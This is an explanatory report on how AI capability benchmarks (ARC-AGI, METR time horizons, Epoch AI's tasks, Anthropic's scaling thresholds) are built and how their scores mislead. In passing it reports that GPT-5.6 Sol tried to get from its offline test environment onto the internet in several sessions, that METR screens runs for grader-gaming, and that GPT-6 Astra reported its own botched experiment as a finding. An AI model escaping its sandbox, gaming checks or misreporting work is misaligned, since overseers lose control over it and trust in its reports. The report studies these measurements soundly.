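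"Floor" is still too strong a word, because these may not be the worst questions. The panel included only models from the first half of 2026 and a little later, so the filter would have missed any easy question that only newer models get wrong. The scores may therefore make the newest models look better than a fresh search for their failures would. Kelly and colleagues recommend refreshing such tests continually. Adding a random sample of easy questions, including those that no model failed, would also show how often the failures occur in practice.

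## ARC-AGI and scores that depend on the test setup

Humanity's First Exam collects easy questions that models have failed. The ARC-AGI tasks are also meant to be easy for people and hard for models, but they are chosen mainly because ordinary people have solved them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the tests, and its co-founder François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. He wanted to measure how well a system works out something new rather than how much it already knows, so the puzzles require only basic ideas, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist.

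### A colour key made of holes

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each before and after the same unexplained change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle whose grids contain a key made of coloured rectangles with holes in them. Every other shape has to take the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes, so if the blue rectangle has two holes, each shape with two holes turns blue. Leading models did badly on symbols like these, which have a meaning only within one puzzle.

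To check that people could solve the puzzles, the researchers paid 407 members of the public to try them in 90-minute sessions, with a $5 bonus for each correct answer. Every puzzle in the final test sets had at least two solvers. People's jobs, technical experience and mathematical background were not clearly related to how well they did, which supports the claim that the puzzles need no special knowledge. Both people and models get two attempts at each test grid, so a model's score is a form of pass@2.

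### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the next version, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to experiment to learn what each key does, how to deal with the guards, how the patrols move and what completes a level. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

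Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. This is what ARC Prize means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. The rule is fairly lenient, since a game that only one person in five can solve would qualify 62% of the time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

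The score also depends on how many moves a player needs. If people who completed a level typically took h actions, and the model took a actions, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. A cap stops very fast solutions from earning much more than 100%. The test ends a level once the model has used five times as many actions as people did. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

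A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on both how much of the games a model completes and how many actions it takes, so it is not a success rate. A model could score 25% by completing every level with twice as many actions as people, or by completing a quarter of the games as efficiently as people and no levels in the rest.

### How quickly models caught up

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
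|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its reports on individual models. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the two November scores on the standard setup in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

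In May 2025, o3 scored 3%, equivalent to about four of the 120 hidden puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues treated any score below 5% as noise. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, equivalent to 115 puzzles. The original ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated, with ten entries in ARC Prize's table tied at 98.5%.

Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 may come from practice on similar puzzles. While testing Google's Gemini 3, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used the standard ARC colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or the code. ARC Prize believes that training on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, deliberate or not, had made the test less novel than intended. Such training can help a model even if it has never seen the hidden puzzles. However, scores also rose in ARC Prize's own competition, where entries run offline on a separate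 private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score went from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

ARC Prize tried to make practice less useful in ARC-AGI-3 by giving the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones. Models' scores still rose from under 1% to over 60% in less than six months. In its best setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won.

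### A harness that deleted the model's reasoning

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games, and found two likely causes in ARC Prize's harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. When that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

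OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Because the formula squares efficiency, the model would have nearly tripled its score by using about 40% fewer moves, without completing any more levels.

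The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The two scores differ in both harness and games, because Opus 5 used the standard harness and played the hidden games. The difference in games is hard to correct for, because ARC Prize's paper says the hidden games are harder than the public ones, while its testing policy says they are easier.

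A test by the developer Jeremy Berman came closer to treating the two models alike. He gave each one a log of the game so far and a computer on which it could write and run code. According to 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% and made about three times as many moves. The software still differed somewhat, because each model ran in its own maker's coding tool. GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to get out of its offline environment and onto the internet in 7 of 25 sessions, which Opus 5 never did. If the environment had been online, GPT-5.6 Sol might have found solutions to the public games.

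### Two scores for every model

Since September 2026, ARC Prize has reported results from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the model maker's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations. GPT-6 Astra played the hidden games with both, at six levels of reasoning effort. Four of them show the pattern:

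| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than its best score on the standard harness, for less money. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize had published both numbers the same day.

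By November the choice of harness decided which company was ahead:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| Leader | Fable by 8.7 points | Astra by 2.3 points |

ARC Prize's results table doesn't list the harness used for the 97.7%, but it must be the adapter if the standard score is 79%. Someone could favour either company using only accurate scores. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% puts OpenAI ahead by 21 points, while comparing Fable's 97.7% with Astra's 70.3% puts Anthropic ahead by 27.

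The results table makes this mistake easy because it lists scores from both harnesses in one column. It shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. On the standard harness alone, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

Luck could also have affected the order. ARC Prize runs a model only once at each setting. The set it uses for these models has 55 hidden games, so each game is worth 1.8 points, and Astra's lead with the adapter is little more than one game. On the standard harness, the usual formula gives a standard error of up to 6.2 points for Astra's score, 5.5 for Fable's, and 8.3 for the difference between them, which is about as large as Fable's lead. A paired comparison, game by game, would probably reduce this error, but neither lead is secure. The 30 points that Astra gained from the adapter are much harder to explain by luck, especially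 since GPT-6 Astra gained at least 35 points at every reasoning level.

### Equal conditions or the best conditions

ARC Prize favors the standard harness because a common interface makes scores comparable, and because it thinks a truly general system should learn a simple game without special support. It also warned in the paper that people can put their own intelligence into a harness. It cited a harness from a team at Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, and concluded that such gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But the Duke team had built its harness around three other games, so the model scored 97.1% on an unfamiliar game, which shows that the gains carry over unevenly.

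OpenAI objects that the standard harness tests a model in a condition that its customers rarely meet. Deleting every model's earlier reasoning can also hurt one company's models more than another's, if the first company trains its models to rely on that reasoning and the second trains its models to write good notes. The November scores can't show whether this happened. Astra gained 30 points from the adapter and Fable gained 19, but Fable started higher and had only 21 points left to gain.

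Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that "are available to all API users". He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

The adapter score is the right one for a claim about ability. Astra's 100% shows that it can learn these games, and its 70.3% isn't evidence against that, just as GPT-3's answers under its default prompt weren't evidence that it couldn't recognise nonsense. The adapter score is also more useful to a customer who will use the same settings. But it is little help in judging which model is better, because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.1% and the test is saturated at that level. The standard harness still separates the models, but it measures only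 how well a model plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down.

### What makes a comparison between companies fair

A comparison of two models should use the standard harness for both, or each maker's general settings for both. The number of attempts has to match as well. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning levels and put the best result in its headline. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the foundation had time to run that model on ARC-AGI-3 at only one reasoning level.

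Both models also need the same spending limit, since more money can buy more reasoning or more attempts. ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than that. Enforcing the limit would have affected the scores, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as wrong. It would probably have lowered Astra's scores more on the standard harness, where every run cost more.

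Hidden tasks matter because a score on public ones can be meaningless. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying the moves of human players. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a more serious result in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In their harness, the model writes a program that imitates each game and uses it to plan. But they reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the higher score, which raises the total partly by luck. They disclosed this rule and say ARC Prize has not verified the result.

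Outside verification means someone other than the developer runs the test. ARC Prize does this itself, publishes replays and has an academic panel review its methods. AI companies are among its donors, but it says they get no influence over testing and no access to the hidden tasks. The weak point is that ARC Prize has to send the hidden games to a company's servers to test its model, so it requires companies not to keep the data. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules required Anthropic to retain what users sent. ARC Prize's table now lists scores for that model on the two older tests, but still none on ARC-AGI-3.

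## METR's time horizons and the 50% success level

ARC Prize compares models with people by counting moves. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this method. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

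A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything an experienced employee does in 12 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed professionals who were new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

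### From timed tasks to a crossing point

Until November 2026, METR used 228 tasks, which ranged from about a second of human work to at most 30 hours. For most tasks, it paid several professionals to finish as quickly as they could and took the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours.) For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timing, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, is the source of the 29% figure.

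METR then tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. Next, it launches six independent runs on each main task, although a METR research note from March 2026 gives eight as typical. METR uses both software and staff to look for runs in which the model cheated by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, and human reviewers correct the scores. They also check that the model had enough tokens to finish. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

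Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and fails:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The formula is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that the family doesn't dominate the result.

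GPT-5 makes a convenient example. METR's figures from August 2025, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Putting both into the formula gives a β of about 0.8, and the curve then gives a horizon for any other success rate:

| Success rate required | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 99% | 29 seconds |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
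| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | 12.5 hours |

METR published only the 80% and 50% figures, but someone could use the same test results to make GPT-5 sound weak by quoting the top row or impressive by quoting the bottom row.

### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

The 29-second figure in the table is not reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a success rate is above 99%, an evaluator needs 299 passes in a row, so METR would need many more tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%.

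The shape of the curve also matters more at very high success levels than at 50%. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. In a research note, METR tried capping the curve at 99.5%, a figure loosely based on how often people slip on trivial tasks, and with that cap a 99.9% horizon wouldn't exist.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. That is plausible, but it concerns only the rate of growth. A user who needs an 80% success rate still has to plan around the 80% horizon of 25 minutes rather than the 50% horizon of about two hours.

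### A third always, a third never, a third sometimes

GPT-5's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that it is inconsistent on each task or that it is reliable on half of them, and the fitted curve alone can't show which. METR's repeated runs show a mix of both. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third in every run, failed about a third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

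This makes a big difference to anyone who plans to retry. If every task had a 50% success rate, GPT-5 would pass 98% of them at least once in six tries. With METR's breakdown, it would pass only about two thirds. GPT-5 may also be less reliable than it looks on some of the tasks it passed all six times, since six passes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 61%.

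Once the reruns have revealed this pattern, more of them do little for the horizon itself. Imagine that there are 20 tasks in this range, and that GPT-5 has a 50% chance on each task in the mixed group. The standard error of its average score on tasks of this length would be:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | 9.5 points |
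| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 9.1 points |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.9 points |

Running 40 different tasks once each would give a better estimate than running 20 tasks six times each, and it would take a third as many attempts. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, as it did with the AIME.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If a model's chance of passing a task depended only on how long the task takes a human, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. Much of a task's difficulty for a particular model evidently depends on things other than its length, and extra runs of the same task mostly repeat the first result. Nguyen and Fithian's own method therefore gives less weight to those extra runs.

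### Claude Opus 4.6 and the shortage of long tasks

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, it was running short of tasks that models usually failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, and that METR would have to build much longer ones.

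METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated time horizon was about five hours, this lowered the upper end of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the others.

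The improvement didn't last long. METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a result of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the 12 hours literally and says that the benchmark is nearly saturated. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on extending the curve beyond the range METR had tested.

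Because there is so little data on long tasks, results on short tasks have a surprising influence on the estimated horizon. In a research note, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on very easy tasks make it slope gently everywhere and reach 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

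The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of the 228 tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from five public AI research tasks that Opus 4.6 had done very well on. It passed one of them in every run, while Opus 4.5 had never passed it. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on the tasks, and the model didn't seem to have memorised them. The research note presents the drop mainly as a sign of how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

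The table lists the research note's main alternatives for Opus 4.6. The fourth figure was calculated for this report from an adjusted value in the note.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| No task counts as longer than 8 hours | about 10.5 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes count as passed | 9 hours |
| Every model's curve has the same steepness | about 8.4 hours |
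| Correction for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for human times | 5.3 hours |

Every alternative gives a lower figure than 12 hours, although the last one is still just inside METR's interval. In its note answering critics of the curve, METR concedes that many other methods are just as reasonable and that most of them lower the latest estimates, but argues that the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty than the choice of curve, and that the published intervals already allow for it. This seems right for the width of the interval, but readers usually remember the central estimate, which was probably too high.

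In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

### How long does a task really take?

The human times are uncertain, because people differ in skill and one person's time is only a rough guide to how long a task usually takes. Using tasks that several people had completed, METR estimates in a research note that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true value. For tasks where METR had to rely on an expert's estimate, the factor is four.

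With errors this large, the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, so any one of them is probably shorter than listed. The same selection effect makes the best of ten chatbot variants look better than it is. A model that passes an overestimated task gets credit for a longer piece of work than it did.

The research note estimated the effect by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to the horizon with no error. For Opus 4.6, this suggested that the horizon would be 25% to 40% lower. The note stresses that this figure is uncertain, since adding errors sometimes didn't change the estimate and sometimes more than doubled it.

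METR also averages only the successful attempts, leaving out people who give up or run out of time, which biases the horizons in the opposite direction. If six people try a task and only the two quickest finish, their average understates how long it would take a typical professional. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections could roughly cancel out, but nobody has yet applied both in one analysis, so it isn't clear which is larger.

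ErnestScribbler also found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizons' doubling time is much less sensitive, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, so the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. An error that grows with task length would affect the measured speed of progress. For instance, if METR had hired better engineers for the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

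### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. For example, tasks that take a person 25 minutes were on average little harder for models than tasks that take 3 minutes.

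Where success rate changes little with task length, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in time horizon. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 52% on 2-minute tasks to 48% on 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is about 8 minutes. A model that scores two points higher at every task length has a horizon of 30 minutes, and one that scores two points lower has a horizon of 2 minutes. The best and worst models are four points apart in success rate, but their horizons differ by a factor of 15.

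So equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new method changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and moved some of those estimates outside METR's original 95% intervals. It also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard analysis did, on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried.

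METR had also tried flexible curves, but they predicted no better than its simpler ones. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because METR fitted a separate curve to each model, which left little data for each curve. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted one shape to all the models together.

Their most interesting result came from calculating an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. When they stretched these scores to fit METR's scale, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how capable models have become, even though its labels in minutes and hours are partly wrong. They don't dispute that the growth was exponential, but they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same relationship, and there could be another flat stretch beyond that point.

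The method may also not suit other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which the time humans took was a weak predictor of whether models could answer questions about videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR released its new chart on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR chose two kinds of new tasks, those estimated to take people far longer than the original set and those that are more open-ended.

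The growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours.

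This fits the earlier trend, but so would almost any other result. GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 3.6 months, Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours would grow to about 46 hours in that time, which is close to a 40-hour week. Starting from the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 instead gives predictions anywhere from 20 to 250 hours.

The new doubling time isn't clearly a sign of acceleration either. It equals about 110 days, and METR's earlier figures depended on which models and tasks it included:

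| Models included | Doubling time with 170 tasks | Doubling time with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row's figure for 228 tasks uses the old estimates for the three oldest models. The lower rows show how much changing the tasks can affect the estimates. When METR enlarged the task set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made progress look faster. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

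Human completion times are also harder to measure for longer tasks. Paying several engineers to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and METR had already relied on estimates for 26 of its 31 longest tasks. If its estimates for week-long tasks are about as accurate as the earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take from 10 to 160 hours.

The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a program can check each answer, but they can't easily do this for a skill like choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm. Newsroom America gives no sample sizes, so we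 can't tell how high a success rate the evaluation-design result rules out. If METR had read 20 designs, for example, a model that produced a useful one 10% of the time would still have had a 12% chance of producing none.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called the move towards more creative evaluations a welcome change and wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

### Epoch AI's employee standard

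Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses a much stricter standard. It gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the work as it would grade an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks in the first round, in October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November Epoch tested newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of many ordinary benchmarks.

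METR's 50% is the share of attempts that succeed completely, while Epoch's 65% is the share of criteria that a piece of work meets. Work can meet most of the criteria and still be unusable. If a task had ten criteria and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. The real criteria probably aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models mostly meet the easier ones. In that case, a model could score 65% on every attempt and never produce acceptable work.

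One of their examples resembles the mistakes in earlier sections. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A model could therefore have a horizon of a working week and still fail every task Epoch gives it. METR's tasks are self-contained and checked by a program, while Epoch's depend on context and are judged by a person. METR has found that agents do much worse when people assess the whole result than when a program runs tests on it. "AI can do a week's work" and "AI can't do any of our jobs" could both describe the same model in the same month, and readers learn little from either claim unless they know what standard was used.

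Epoch's headline that no model passed anything also depends on which tasks remain in the test. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 can now produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. If that task had stayed in, Epoch probably couldn't have made the claim. Removing such tasks makes sense for a test of what models still can't do, but if Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, models will always fail most of what is left.

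Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work, even though "most of the time" is well short of 100%. A bad chart is easy to spot, and asking for another takes little effort. For work like that, a horizon at 50% or 80% success may be a better guide than a rule that every result must be usable without checking.

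## Anthropic's capability thresholds and the burden of ruling an ability out

If a chart turns out badly, Epoch only has to try again. But a model that helped someone build a biological weapon even once could cause a catastrophe, and evaluators can't directly test whether a model can do this.

Some AI developers handle such dangers with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules first published in September 2023. A capability threshold reverses the usual burden of proof, so the developer has to show that the model lacks the ability, and should otherwise act as though the model has it.

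Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the company had to have the stronger safeguards in place, so a model just below a threshold was treated the same as one above it.

### Weapons and automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a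 world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

The threshold for automated research can be crossed in two ways. Anthropic's models might become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress might accelerate dramatically, which means that three things are true:

- AI abilities improve at least twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period without much help from AI.
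- It is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at twice that pace multiplies them by 9 × 9, or 81.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold repeatedly:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
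| March 2025 | Splits it into full automation of entry-level research and dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | Describes acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| April 2026 | Clarifies that this means progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes |

The July change matters if progress would otherwise have slowed. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate but AI tools restored it, the tools have doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall rate may stay steady.

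### Claude Opus 4 and the trial that came too close

Anthropic prepared its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards before it knew that any model needed them. They include extra security against theft of the model and software that blocks help with weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't require them, but that there was a growing risk that later models would.

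In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold but couldn't rule it out, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

One important piece of evidence was a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic described it in the model's system card, the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes at release. One group had only the internet, while another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people. The plans scored 25% on average without the model and 63% with it, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had estimated that an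 uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

The company was trying to prove that its model was safe, and this result did not prove that, though it would not have proved the model dangerous either. Scores varied by about 13 points either way in each group. If that figure is the standard deviation between participants, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, so the trial could not show that the true uplift was below 2.8. The trial also could never have reached the upper mark of 5, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have counted as an uplift of only 4.

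*CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the lower weapons threshold as "likely crossed". According to a news story on Webull, in August 2026 Anthropic stopped short of saying that its models could replace the scarce experts that the higher threshold refers to, and stressed the uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the safeguards have been commercially costly but that the company has seen "concerning results" in uplift trials and has blocked possible attempts at misuse.

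A correct decision about a threshold protects people only if the safeguards it triggers are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking software did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse.

### Where to put a safe pass mark

Evaluators can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so they test proxy tasks instead. To rule an ability out, the proxy should be a necessary part of the dangerous task and easier than the whole of it. Writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out, so a model that can't help with the plan probably can't help with the weapon. Success on the proxy is much weaker evidence, since someone with an excellent plan may still fail in the laboratory.

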